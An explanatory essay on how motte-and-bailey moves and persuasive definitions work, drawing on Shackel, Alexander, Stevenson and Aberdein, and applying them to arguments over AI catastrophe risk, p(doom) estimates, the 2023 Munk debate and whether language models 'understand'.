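# Motte-and-bailey moves and persuasive definitions in AI risk debates

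## Weak and strong claims in the argument over AI risk

The argument over AI risk is about whether advanced artificial intelligence could bring disaster on humanity, how likely that is, and what governments and companies should do about it. A few researchers and philosophers had debated these questions for decades before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 brought them a mass audience. People on every side complain that their opponents defend a modest claim and then argue as if they had established a bolder one. Philosophy has two terms for such moves. Nicholas Shackel's "motte-and-bailey doctrine" is a set of beliefs whose holders retreat under criticism to a claim that is easy to defend, then later return to one that is harder to defend. Charles Stevenson's "persuasive definition" changes what a word applies to while keeping the approval or disapproval it carries. Whether either term fits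 a case depends on exactly what someone claimed.

### Possible and probable

In *AI Doomerism in 1879*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Gross (2025) pointed readers to a chapter by George Eliot whose narrator imagines machines that repair and reproduce themselves and finally supersede humanity. One commenter argued that if a novelist could foresee the danger in 1879, the case made by people who now expect AI to end in catastrophe cannot rest in any deep way on technical facts about modern machine learning. Another replied that the basic idea, that something smarter than humans might displace them, is simple and nobody pretends otherwise, and that technical knowledge then raises or lowers the probability.

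The critic answered that this showed only what is possible, while he was discussing "what people claim is probable". He accepted that advanced AI could be dangerous, which he thought was as easy to grant as the same claim about extraterrestrials or large-scale human cloning. But he said the claim that doom is likely needs much stronger evidence.

On that point he was right. To show that AI could be dangerous, it is enough to describe one course of events that contradicts nothing we know. To show that doom is likely, someone has to put a probability on each step. Suppose, for illustration, that disaster requires four things in turn: somebody builds AI far more capable than people, its goals conflict with ours, nobody corrects the fault in time, and the system has the means to prevail. If each step has an even chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has a chance of about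 6 per cent. At 80 per cent a step it comes to about 41 per cent, and an overall figure above 90 per cent needs more than 97 per cent at every step. A story that makes all four steps conceivable supports none of these numbers. (Nor does the sum favour a low figure, since there may be several separate routes to disaster and their chances add up.)

The critic used "AI doom" to mean that doom is more likely than not. One person arguing with him also held a position between the two claims. This person put the probability of doom below 50 per cent but was "still very concerned", and thought a figure above 5 per cent was reasonable on old, abstract grounds alone.

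### How claims differ in strength

A claim about AI risk can be stronger or weaker in five respects, one of which is probability. In each row of the table, claims further to the right are stronger and need more evidence.

| What varies | Weakest | | | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | possible | worth insuring against | likely | near-certain |
| Harm | serious | catastrophic | existential | extinction |
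| System that would cause it | superintelligence | AGI | AGI built by present methods | AI already in use |
| Date | eventually | this century | within twenty years | within a few years |
| Policy said to follow | more research | binding rules | a pause | a ban |

Calling a risk "worth insuring against" is a claim about both its probability and its stakes. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, measured the seriousness of a risk by how many people it would affect, how badly, and how probable it is. He argued that when the stakes are as large as humanity's whole future, even a small probability can matter a great deal. He also used "risk" in a sense where not knowing whether something is safe is enough to make it a risk. For example, an empty cave is unsafe to enter if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives there. Someone who calls AI a risk in this sense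 means that we don't know whether it is safe, but many listeners will take them to mean that disaster is likely.

Researchers often summarise their views with a single number, "p(doom)", the probability they give to a catastrophe caused by AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 10–20 per cent for the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, 20 per cent for the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, over 95 per cent for Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the danger, and 99.9 per cent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives about 50 per cent for Hinton and zero for Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher. These figures are hard to compare because many carry no time frame, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes, and because "doom" can mean either extinction or permanent disempowerment, depending on who is using it.

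Softer wording hides the spread altogether. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts. He found that 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and that 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those shares add up to 120 per cent, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. There is no contradiction in that. A person can think that a risk deserves professional attention and also that its publicists exaggerate it. But a headline built on either figure would place the same respondents on opposite sides. (The sample is small, and only about a tenth of the people Field wrote to replied.)

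The words for harm cause a different confusion, because "existential risk" covers more than extinction. Bostrom defines it as a risk that could bring intelligent life from Earth to an early end or permanently destroy most of its potential for desirable development. Extinction is one of his four classes. In the others, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, reaches it in an irremediably flawed form, or reaches it with good prospects and then ruins them. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) gave the example of a totalitarian regime that prevents all rebellion by mass surveillance and lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano kills everyone. They argued that the existential catastrophe happens when the regime takes hold. They also proposed a wider definition, the loss of a large fraction of the future's expected value, because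 potential is not all or nothing.

"AI poses an existential risk" is therefore a weaker claim than "AI poses an extinction risk", although the two sound alike to most people. Cotton-Barratt and Ord advised writers to use "extinction risk" wherever that term will do. Even careful authors still confuse the two terms. *The Economics of p(doom)* attributes to Toby Ord's 2020 book, *The Precipice*, an estimate of about one in six for the probability of "human extinction" by 2100, most of it due to AI. Ord gave that figure for existential catastrophe, which includes futures where some people survive.

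Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all of it. There is no agreed definition of AGI. Field asked his respondents about systems better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, which is a far higher bar than most people's idea of "human-level".

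Alignment is the match between a machine's objectives and human values. Misalignment is easily confused with loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with control either impossible or extremely costly to regain. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes the two because people could lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. The *International AI Safety Report* calls loss of control a risk of uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity. On the scale above, that claim is a reason for insurance but is much weaker than a forecast.

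### What a debate does with an unspecified claim

Date and policy cause the most trouble in live argument, as one well-known debate shows. In June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, debated the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* records that 67 per cent of the audience favoured the motion at the start. It is hard to know what they supported, because the motion specified no probability, system, date or policy.

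In *Munk AI debate*, Byrnes (2023), who sided with Bengio and Tegmark, described where the four speakers had talked past each other. Bengio and Tegmark thought superhuman AI might arrive in five to twenty years, and cited large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as a reason. LeCun accepted a similar span for human-level AI but denied that language models would lead to it. Mitchell did not expect either kind of AI in the foreseeable future. None of this bears directly on the motion. Byrnes remarked that if astronomers found a giant meteor due to strike in 2123, nobody would dispute the term "existential threat". He also faulted Bengio, on his own side, for nearly conceding that worry about AI makes sense only if dangerous AI is less than twenty years away.

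LeCun also held that there was no existential risk because engineers would solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the risk so that somebody would solve it. Byrnes compared this with fire in a city. An outside observer would say that fires spreading from street to street are not a large problem, while the fire chief thinks about them constantly. Both can be right, because the observer's estimate of the danger takes the fire department's work into account and the chief's does not. A p(doom) is ambiguous in the same way unless the person giving it says whether it takes into account the work people will do to reduce the risk.

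All four speakers and the moderator also drifted from the size of the risk to the merits of various policies, which need separate arguments. Byrnes himself put the chance of human extinction from AI within fifty years above 10 per cent, yet weakly opposed the ban on large training runs that others were then proposing. *The Economics of p(doom)* observed in March 2025 that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI had mentioned figures of about 10–25 per cent in interviews while continuing development. That may be reckless, but a high estimate supports a pause only when combined with a further premise about the benefits and drawbacks of pausing.

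Sceptics also make claims of varying strength. A weak one is "nobody has shown that doom is likely", which a sceptic can defend by finding a gap in the other side's case. A strong one is "the chance is effectively zero", which is much harder to defend because, as Bostrom explained, an analysis that finds a tiny probability may be mistaken. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that it contains a hidden flaw, and a one in a hundred chance of catastrophe if it does. The overall probability is then about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the figure in the analysis.

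A commenter on Byrnes's post went further, arguing that sceptics who rely on distant dates must be sure enough of them to stake their lives. A second commenter thought this came too close to "Pascal's mugging", an argument in which the stakes are so vast that any probability, however small, is enough to justify acting. The reply was that a 0.0001 per cent chance of extinction, in a world of eight billion people, is an expected loss of 8,000 lives. The worry about Pascal's mugging is fair when somebody moves from a tiny probability to a drastic policy, but it is not a reason to estimate the probability at zero.

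### Three camps in a two-sided argument

"The worried side" here means people who think advanced AI carries a serious risk of catastrophe, and "the sceptical side" means people who doubt that it does. Views vary within each side. A third group, people who promote AI, mostly fear that alarm and regulation will deprive the world of its benefits.

The 2023 LessWrong post *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public* described the dispute as a triangle of "doomers", "realists" and "boosters". The realists, among whom it counted Mitchell and the researcher Timnit Gebru, care most about what powerful people and companies do with AI now. On almost every question, two of the camps side against the third. Doomers and realists agree that boosters play down serious dangers. Realists and boosters agree that extinction should not be a large worry at present. Doomers and boosters agree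 that AI is advancing very fast and that AGI may be near.

The labels are rough, and as one reader objected, "realist" somewhat prejudges the matter. Another pointed out that the scheme has no place for the company heads who call AI a grave danger and build it anyway. Bengio does not fit well either, because he worries about both catastrophe and concentrated power. Still, the triangle captures a difference between LeCun and Mitchell that a two-sided picture of the Munk debate misses. LeCun, whom the post counts as a booster, thinks that powerful AI is coming and that engineers can make it safe. According to *Munk Debate on AI*, another account of the evening, Mitchell's central view was that superhuman AI is too far off to take seriously now.

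A worried speaker who shows that AI is advancing quickly has answered Mitchell but not LeCun, who agrees that it is. A realist who shows that chatbots fall short of their advertising has answered the boosters, but someone who fears a later system can accept everything the realist says. A listener who groups LeCun and Mitchell together as "the sceptics" may conclude that sceptics think AI is both too weak to threaten anyone and about to transform the world, a view that is very easy to refute and that nobody on the stage held.

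At least part of the disagreement over AI risk is about substance rather than wording. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a set of language models to extract arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman Podcast, and paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones. On existential risk, 82 per cent of the pairs were real contradictions, meaning that no single speaker could hold both conclusions, compared with 26 per cent on AI's effects on human relationships. The researchers also traced the existential-risk disputes to their roots. About 40 per cent of those roots were differing beliefs about causes, 26 per cent were differing forecasts, and only about 4 per cent were differing definitions.

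That is good evidence that guests on this programme disagree about the world and not merely about words, but it is weaker evidence about how they argue. The method compares one stated conclusion with another, so it would not catch a speaker who moves from a modest conclusion to a bold one within minutes. Koçak and colleagues also found that speakers left about 40 per cent of their definitional premises unstated, so such shifts could go unnoticed.

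Each side accuses the other of retreating to a weaker claim when challenged. Sceptics say that people worried about AI fall back on "AI could be dangerous" but otherwise argue as if doom were likely. Those who are worried say that sceptics fall back on "nobody has shown that doom is likely" but otherwise argue as if there were no danger.

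## What a motte-and-bailey doctrine is

The name for this kind of retreat comes from *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (Shackel 2005). The paper catalogues rhetorical devices that, in Shackel's view, kept postmodernist ideas about truth and reason in circulation long after philosophers had refuted them. He compared one of these devices to a type of medieval castle called a motte-and-bailey.

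A motte-and-bailey castle has a stone tower on a mound (the motte), surrounded by pleasant land (the bailey) with a ditch or other barrier at its edge. People want to live on the land rather than in the tower, which is dark and damp. The ditch helps the defenders fend off a few raiders but won't stop a serious assault, so when one comes they retreat to the tower. When the attackers give up, the defenders return to the land.

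In an argument, the bailey is a claim that someone wants others to accept but cannot defend well, and the motte is a claim they can defend easily but have little interest in. Shackel used "doctrine" for either a single belief or a whole body of beliefs. He wrote that "systematic vacillation" between the two claims sustains a motte-and-bailey doctrine, so a single retreat to the motte is not enough to make one.

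In a 2014 blog post, Shackel gave the example "morality is socially constructed". This sounds like radical relativism, the view that things are right or wrong only by the conventions of some society. Suppose a listener asks whether slavery was therefore right wherever most people approved of it. The speaker replies that by "morality" she meant only people's beliefs about right and wrong. Those beliefs do have social origins, if only because people acquire many of them through language. Hardly anyone would deny this, but it has no bearing on whether slavery was wrong. If the speaker then tells her next audience that no society's morality is better than any other's, she has returned to the bailey.

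### Truisms and redefinitions

Shackel called a sentence like this one a "Troll's Truism", an ambiguous statement "by which an exciting falsehood may trade on a trivial truth". Another of his examples involves a hoax by the physicist Alan Sokal, who published a parody of postmodernist writing as serious scholarship. The parody included a denial that there is an external world independent of human beings. The literary theorist Stanley Fish replied that sociologists of science think no such thing, and that the world is of course real and only the vocabularies people use to describe it are social constructions. Shackel regarded this as a retreat to the trivial truth. He also pointed to Berger and Luckmann's book *The Social Construction of Reality*, which explains early on that it means the construction of belief.

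A Troll's Truism relies on an ambiguity already present in ordinary language. A writer can also create an ambiguity by giving a familiar word an arbitrary new meaning. Shackel called this "Humpty-Dumptying", after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who uses "glory" to mean "a nice knock-down argument". His main case was the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who wrote that truth "is already power" and that intellectuals should seek a new politics of truth. Foucault also wrote that "truth" should be understood as a system of ordered procedures for producing, regulating and circulating statements. When Shackel replaced each "truth" in the passage with that definition, the result was a series of rather ordinary remarks about social institutions.

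Foucault's defenders say that he was entitled to define his terms. Shackel replied that Foucault wanted readers to think he was offering a theory of truth, since otherwise he had no reason to use the word "truth". This reply is persuasive up to a point, but a special definition does no harm if the author keeps to it and readers know about it. Shackel's method of replacing the word with its definition is a good way to check for harm. If the argument is just as convincing after the replacement, the redefinition was only a convenience. If the argument is no longer interesting, its interest came from the word's old meaning.

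### Why Shackel denies that it is a fallacy

The blogger Scott Alexander popularized the term in 2014. Slate Star Codex's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte*, the fuller of his two posts on the subject that year, gave six examples, from religion, feminism, quack medicine and elsewhere. One is close to the argument over AI risk. Alexander wrote that some futurists say they are certain of a coming "singularity", and when questioned explain that the word only means a time when technology has become too strange to imagine. The rest of the time, he said, they use it to mean an intelligence explosion, a specific scenario that "needs a lot more evidence".

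Alexander called the pattern a fallacy, and many people have followed him. Shackel objected that a fallacy is an invalid argument, whereas a doctrine is a body of propositions, not an argument. He also denied that the pattern has to involve equivocation, which is using one word in two senses where the argument needs a single sense. His own leading cases do depend on words with two meanings, so Alexander's example of quack medicine illustrates the point better. A healer tells patients that a treatment will cure cancer. When shown evidence that it doesn't work, he says that people need hope and that even a placebo can relieve stress. Then he goes back to promising cures. His words keep the same meanings throughout, but the proposition he defends is different from the one that was challenged.

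To show that someone has committed a fallacy, we need a single argument to examine, and remarks by two different people don't make one. But a doctrine can have many adherents, some of whom advance the bailey while others defend the motte. Shackel thought that people who openly adhere to the same doctrine can be criticized for this, although it is harder to say the same of people who merely support a common cause.

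People can follow this pattern without scheming. Boudry's doctoral thesis, *Here be Dragons* (2011), discusses Shackel's idea in a chapter based on a paper he wrote with Johan Braeckman about how belief systems become immune to criticism. Boudry used the term "deflationary revision" for defending a specific and exciting theory until it runs into trouble, then reinterpreting it as something trivial or uninteresting. For example, after a prediction that Christ would return in 1873–74 had failed, Jehovah's Witnesses held that he had returned as an invisible spirit. Boudry argued that such moves need little conscious deliberation, since the way a belief system is built can make them come naturally to a sincere believer. A critic can point out the pattern without accusing anyone of lying, although Shackel himself wrote of dishonesty and trickery.

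A deflationary revision involves a retreat to a weaker claim but not a return to the stronger one. Boudry illustrated the return with Michael Behe, an advocate of intelligent design, who calls a biological system "irreducibly complex" if it stops working when any one of its parts is removed. Behe argued that such a system could not have evolved by natural selection, because any precursor that lacked a part would not have worked. Biologists answer that evolution often takes indirect routes and reuses parts that once did something else. According to Boudry, Behe responds by retreating to the undisputed observation that some systems fail when they lose a part, and then goes on using the concept as if it were a serious problem for evolutionary theory.

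Boudry also took two terms from the philosopher André Kukla. In a "switcheroo", someone argues for the weak reading of a hypothesis, then pretends to have established a strong one. In a "reverse switcheroo", someone puts forward the strong reading, gets into difficulty, and claims to have meant the weak one all along. Kukla remarked that a person who alternates between the two can maintain an indefensible position forever.

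### "Motte, therefore bailey"

Shackel denied that the doctrine is itself a fallacy, but he thought it gives people the opportunity to commit one. They can present arguments for the motte as if they supported the bailey, and in its crudest form the inference is just "Motte, therefore Bailey". Alexander gave a clear example in his post on Slate Star Codex. He reported that critics of the "rationalist" community complain that it defines rationality as whatever helps you to achieve your goals, which nobody could object to. According to these critics, once you agree that more rationality would be good, the community's members suggest you have admitted that everyone should learn Bayesian statistics.

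The weakness of this inference can be put in numbers. Call the bailey B and the motte M, and suppose that B entails M, as "AI will probably cause a catastrophe" entails "AI could cause a catastrophe". B is then never true without M, so the probability that both are true is just the probability of B. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(B given M) = P(B and M) / P(M) = P(B) / P(M).

Suppose a listener gives B a probability of 0.18. The effect of granting M depends on how likely the listener thought M was beforehand.

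| P(M) beforehand | P(B) beforehand | P(B) once M is granted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

A listener who was already 90 per cent sure of the motte should raise the probability of the bailey only from 0.18 to 0.20. One who gave the motte an even chance should double the probability of the bailey, but should still think it more likely false than true. In general, granting M multiplies the probability of B by 1/P(M). This factor is close to 1 when almost everybody accepts M, so the less controversial mottes, which are easier to defend, give the bailey less support.

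These figures are also upper limits for the inference. If B does not entail M, the multiplier is P(M given B)/P(M), which is smaller than 1/P(M). In quack medicine, for example, the claim that a treatment cures cancer does not entail that patients need hope, and learning that they need hope is hardly a reason to think the treatment works.

The same arithmetic applies to both sides of the argument over AI. Someone who is 95 per cent sure that AI could cause a catastrophe, and 10 per cent sure that it will, should raise the second figure to at most 10.5 per cent after hearing a flawless defence of the first claim. On the sceptical side, the claim that the risk is negligible entails the weaker claim that nobody has shown the risk to be large. Someone who gives these claims probabilities of 30 and 90 per cent should raise the first to 33 per cent when the worried side concedes the second.

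To get from the weak claim to the strong one, a speaker needs a bridging premise. The worried side might offer a reason to think that developers will probably fail to correct a dangerous system in time, and the sceptical side might offer a reason to think that a large risk would have left evidence by now. Arguing from the motte together with such a premise is not a fallacy, and the dispute is then about whether the premise is true.

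It is also reasonable to defend the motte when someone has attacked it. If the bailey (B) entails the motte (M), a proof that M is false also proves that B is false, so anyone who believes B has good reason to answer objections to M. A successful answer removes the objection but adds little support for B.

### Patterns that look similar

Suppose a company announces that its new system can do a radiologist's job. A radiologist objects that her job includes advising surgeons and talking to patients. The company replies that it only meant that the system had matched radiologists at spotting tumours in one trial. A month later, it tells investors that the system can do a radiologist's job. The company has followed the motte-and-bailey pattern by retreating to a weaker claim when challenged and later returning to the stronger one.

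If the company argued that its system reads scans, that reading scans is a radiologist's job, and that the system can therefore do the job, it would be equivocating. "Reading" means sorting images in the first premise and giving a medical opinion in the second. We could find this fault from the argument alone, without knowing what else the company had said. To find a motte-and-bailey pattern, we have to compare what people say under challenge with what they say at other times.

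Moving the goalposts means changing the standard of proof after someone has met it. A critic might promise to accept that the system is good enough if it matches radiologists in a trial, then demand trials in ten hospitals when it does. The critic still claims that the system isn't good enough, and has changed only the evidence needed to overturn that claim. Moving the goalposts and a motte-and-bailey can occur together. Boudry thought that the ambiguity in "irreducible complexity" allowed Behe to keep moving the goalposts.

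A straw man distorts an opponent's claim to make it easier to attack, for instance by saying that the company thinks hospitals no longer need doctors. Alexander was more interested in a variant he called the "weak man", in which someone on the other side really does make the foolish claim, but that person is unrepresentative. He saw this as the mirror image of the motte and bailey, because it replaces an opponent's position with one that is harder to defend, while people who retreat to a motte replace their own with one that is easier to defend. As a result, an argument can stall with one person complaining of a weak man and the other of a motte and bailey.

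Alexander's remedy was to drop the disputed word and debate one specific proposition, which makes it obvious when somebody changes the subject. That works well for the rest of the conversation, but it doesn't settle what either person was claiming before. People say "I never said that" both when they are retreating and when a critic has misrepresented them, so the only way to tell which is to look at what they said earlier.

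An honest revision begins the same way as a retreat. The company might admit that it had overstated its case, correct the announcement and from then on claim only what the trial showed, thereby giving up the bailey. It could fairly make the larger claim again later if it had since gathered evidence that the system could do the rest of the job. For some time after a retreat, an observer cannot know whether the speaker will return to the larger claim. Boudry noted that it may also be unclear whether a weaker claim revises the original or only spells out an ambiguity that was there from the start. A speaker can remove the doubt by openly saying "I claimed too much", though few people do.

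Finally, the company might state both claims and argue for each. It could publish the trial to support the claim about tumours, and give separate reasons for expecting the system to take over the whole job within ten years. Anyone could then accept the trial and reject the forecast. Most serious positions combine a well-supported core with more speculative claims. The core is easier to defend, which is a problem only when someone uses it to deflect criticism of the other claims.

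### Whether the diagnosis is "invariably fatal"

In both the paper and the post, Shackel wrote that diagnosing a philosophical doctrine as a motte-and-bailey doctrine is "invariably fatal". If he meant that the diagnosis refutes the bailey, he was wrong. It shows that people have defended a claim badly, but people often defend true claims badly, and rejecting a conclusion merely because someone argued for it fallaciously is itself a fallacy. For example, somebody who believes that smoking causes cancer might, when pressed for evidence, fall back on saying that smoke is unpleasant to breathe, but smoking still causes cancer.

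Besides diagnosing a motte-and-bailey in Foucault, Shackel argued against the bailey directly. He considered the possibility that Foucault was offering a real theory of truth, on which a statement is true if and only if society has manufactured it by the right procedures. Drawing on the logician Alfred Tarski, he argued that any theory of truth must be compatible with every sentence of the form "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white". He then applied Foucault's theory to the world of two thousand years ago, when the belief that the sun revolves around the earth was a product of society. The theory makes that belief true, so by Tarski's condition the sun revolved around the earth, which is absurd. A defender of Foucault could reject Tarski's condition, to which Shackel replied that it only describes how everyone uses the word "true". Whoever is right about that, the threat to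 the bailey comes from this argument. The diagnosis only stops Foucault's defenders from escaping the argument by saying that he never meant truth.

Calling a doctrine a motte-and-bailey also does not refute its motte. Facts and Other Stubborn Things (2015), a blog, noted that Shackel seemed to have no quarrel with the defensible core of postmodernism, which it took to be roughly the idea that our beliefs have no ultimate foundation. It recommended pragmatism as a way to "Keep the postmodernist motte, skip the bailey", and praised the American philosopher Richard Rorty for insisting that he was no relativist and for making ordinary practical claims. Shackel had listed Rorty among the offenders, so Shackel and the blog both accepted the concept but disagreed about whether it applied to him. Settling this would require checking what Rorty wrote.

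One complaint about Shackel's account is that it doesn't make clear what the diagnosis applies to. He often writes as if we knew the motte to be true and the bailey to be false, but in a live dispute nobody knows this. He also treats being "lightly defensible" as a property of the claim, when it depends on who is defending the claim and what they know. A specialist may have good arguments for a position that a newcomer can only abandon. And because people vacillate between the motte and the bailey in the course of arguments, we cannot detect the vacillation by examining the position on its own.

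How much a retreat counts against a claim depends on who retreats. If the best-informed advocates of a claim repeatedly decline to defend it, that is some evidence against it, because they would presumably use good arguments if they had any. A retreat by a company's press officer or an anonymous commenter is almost no evidence. Retreats from forecasts about AI need particular care, since a forecast can be hard to defend now simply because the events that would confirm it have not happened.

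On a more modest reading, Shackel was nearly right. Once people notice adherents switching between the motte and the bailey, they will no longer accept a defence of the motte as an answer to criticism of the bailey. The bailey then needs its own evidence, and a doctrine that had survived only through this switching would not last long. But "invariably" is too strong, since it assumes that the adherents notice the diagnosis and care about it. Shackel told Murawski (2020), who was reporting on the term's spread into political argument, that it was "scary" to see how belief systems defend themselves against obvious refutations.

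## What a persuasive definition is, and when it is legitimate

Foucault's definition of "truth" had force because people value truth. He changed what the word applied to, but his readers still felt the same way about it. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson had described this device long before Shackel wrote. He introduced the term "persuasive definition" in a 1938 article and developed the idea in *Ethics and Language* (1944).

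In *Persuasive Definitions and Public Policy Arguments*, Walton reproduces the book's main example, a conversation about a mutual friend. A critic says that the friend has had little formal education, speaks in rough sentences and makes obvious literary references, and so lacks culture. The friend's defender grants most of this but calls such things the "empty shell" of culture. He says that "culture" in the true and full sense means imaginative sensitivity and originality, and that their friend has more of it than many people with better schooling.

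The two largely agree about what their friend is like but disagree about whether to admire him. Both know that "cultured" is a compliment, so the defender changes what the word means, hoping the critic will think better of him.

Stevenson distinguished a word's descriptive meaning, which is what it applies to, from its emotive meaning, which is the attitude it expresses or arouses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, he thought either could change without the other, and that comparing a word with a neutral phrase for the same thing was a rough test of this. If Americans feel more warmly about "democracy" than about "government where rule is by popular vote", the extra warmth comes from the word and may remain even if the word comes to describe something else.

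According to Walton, a persuasive definition works only if the word carries strong feeling, its descriptive meaning is loose enough to shift, the feeling stays the same when the meaning shifts, and the listener doesn't notice the change. A listener who noticed that a word's meaning had shifted from learning to originality might ask why originality deserves the admiration he used to feel for learning.

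Speakers often introduce a persuasive definition with the word "true" or "real". One of Stevenson's examples is "true courage", defined as strength against adverse public opinion. He also quoted a character in an Aldous Huxley novel who mocks brewers for praising "true temperance", meaning a bottle of claret with each meal and three double whiskies after dinner. These words justify a closer look, but they don't prove that the speaker is redefining a term. A jeweller who says a stone is not a real diamond has not redefined "diamond", because jewellers agree on how to tell diamonds from glass.

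Stevenson also described the converse, the quasi-definition, which changes the attitude a word expresses but not what it refers to. The defender could have let "culture" go on meaning wide reading and called it fool's gold. A group that comes to dislike some aspects of democracy but not others could use either device. They can keep using "democracy" for the whole system and let the word become less favorable, or they can keep it favorable and apply it only to the parts they like.

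### Sense, reference and tone

Stevenson held that moral language serves mainly to express and influence attitudes, and he explained meaning by the psychological responses that words tend to cause. Few philosophers now accept that theory of meaning, but Aberdein (1998) showed in *Persuasive Definition* that the concept of persuasive definition does not depend on it. He replaced descriptive and emotive meaning with the German logician Gottlob Frege's distinction between sense, reference and tone. The sense of an expression is what we grasp when we understand it, its reference is what it picks out, and its tone is any further aspect of its meaning that doesn't affect whether a sentence is true. "He is a patriot and supports the government" is true in the same circumstances as "He is a patriot but supports the government", though "but" suggests that patriots usually don't support the government.

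On this account, a persuasive definition changes a word's sense, its reference or both, while the speaker presents the tone as unchanged. The table lists some of the possibilities that *Raising the Tone* (Aberdein, 2006) distinguishes.

| Move | Word | Tone | Sense and reference | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive definition | kept | kept | one or both change | "true temperance" |
| Quasi-definition | kept | changed | at least one kept | reclaiming "queer" as a term of pride |
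| Euphemism | changed | improved | kept | "the Kindly Ones" for the Furies |

A word's tone can be poetic, bureaucratic or full of jargon, or simply express praise or blame, so a redefined word may still sound scientifically authoritative as well as approving.

### When redefinition is fair

Logic textbooks usually treat persuasive definitions as fallacies, but Stevenson did not, and some are plainly harmless. Aberdein cites a saying attributed to Gandhi that something is a victory only if the defeated do not hate the victor, which misleads nobody about who won a battle.

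An established definition can also be used to persuade, so the person proposing a new one shouldn't be the only one who has to justify it. ICAR's *Persuasive Definition*, an entry from a French research laboratory that studies language, objects that Stevenson treats only the defender's definition as persuasive. The word "culture" was already vague, and the critic uses its traditional definition to deny that the friend is cultured, just as the defender uses a new one to argue that he is.

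In 1995 the philosopher Keith Burgess-Jackson proposed a criterion based on this vagueness. He distinguished cases where a word clearly applies, cases where it clearly doesn't, and borderline cases. For example, a sprinter is clearly an athlete, somebody watching the race on television clearly isn't, and a professional video-game player is a borderline case. Burgess-Jackson would reject a definition that counted the viewer as an athlete, because reclassifying a clear case deceives people. He would allow one that included the video-game player if a theory supported it, such as a theory of what training and competition have in common.

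Aberdein objects that a theory can create the borderline cases it is then used to settle. If somebody developed a theory on which devoted spectators take part in the contest, spectators would become a disputed case, and the theorist could settle the dispute in their favour. Burgess-Jackson was defending a radical feminist definition of rape that covers any intercourse the woman has not initiated out of genuine desire, including much intercourse within marriage, whereas liberal definitions are based on consent. As Aberdein reads the criterion, the radical definition passes simply because people have seriously put it forward, and only a redefinition with no theory behind it could fail.

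One repair would be to require that the cases were borderline before the theory appeared. Aberdein rejected this requirement as hard to establish and too strict. It would make Gandhi's remark illegitimate, since nobody had thought "victory" especially unclear.

He proposed a different criterion. The definer must tell the other person that the definition comes from a theory, and must justify the redefinition, including why the new sense should use the old word instead of a new one. A good reason will usually point to some core of meaning that both definitions share. When astronomers redefined "planet" to fit a sun-centred system, they could point at the planets and say they were still talking about those. The justification needed grows with how much depends on the definition, from a little for an aphorism to a lot for an argument that fails without it.

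This criterion applies to uses of a definition, so the same definition can be fair in one place and unfair in another. Aberdein concluded that radical feminists could legitimately advance their definition if they took care to explain it, but would mislead people if they relied on it without explanation. In his 2006 paper he added that it is fair to accuse someone of this fault only when they have not given the explanation. He also argued that the fault is usually negligence rather than deceit, because people easily confuse themselves with such definitions.

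A persuasive definition can also backfire, because the person who redefines a word can't guarantee that it will keep its emotional force. Critics of the radical definition feared that it would weaken people's condemnation of rape, and Aberdein thought this likely if the public adopted the definition without the theory behind it.

Macagno and Walton (2008), in *The Argumentative Structure of Persuasive Definitions*, proposed treating such definitions as implicit arguments, which listeners may not notice but can challenge once they do. On this view, the defender first argues that whoever has imaginative sensitivity is cultured, so his friend, who has it, is cultured. He then relies on the value judgement that cultured people deserve admiration. The critic accepted that judgement when "cultured" meant well-read, but he can now withdraw it, which Macagno and Walton called a conflict of values.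 He can also accept the judgement and deny that sensitivity makes anyone cultured, which they called a conflict of classification.

### "Real understanding"

"Understand" is a word of praise, and until recently nobody had to decide whether it applied to software that writes fluent prose. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the word has no universally agreed definition. It quotes one proposal that defines understanding as causal knowledge about concepts and how they relate, and describes a framework in which a machine can have understanding on some accounts and lack it on others, such as those that require satisfactory internal models of the world.

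Burgess-Jackson's criterion does not help much here. Many people would call language models a borderline case, which would leave both sides free to adopt a definition that suits them. Others think it obvious that a text predictor understands nothing, so for them any definition that counts it as understanding reclassifies a clear case. Each side will say the other has put the border in the wrong place.

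Disclosure is a more useful test, and the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller passed it in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They defined meaning as the relation between expressions and the intentions people use them to communicate, and understanding as recovering the intention from the expression. They argued that a system cannot learn that relation from the form of language alone, with nothing to connect the words to the world. In their thought experiment, a clever octopus taps an undersea cable between two stranded people and learns to imitate one of them from patterns in the messages. It can manage small talk. But when a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot help because it doesn't know what the words refer to.

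Bender and Koller also acknowledged that if the training data connect language to something outside it, a system might learn meaning to the extent that the data convey it. Anyone who applies their conclusion to a system that also learns from images, or from the results of running computer code, therefore needs a further argument.

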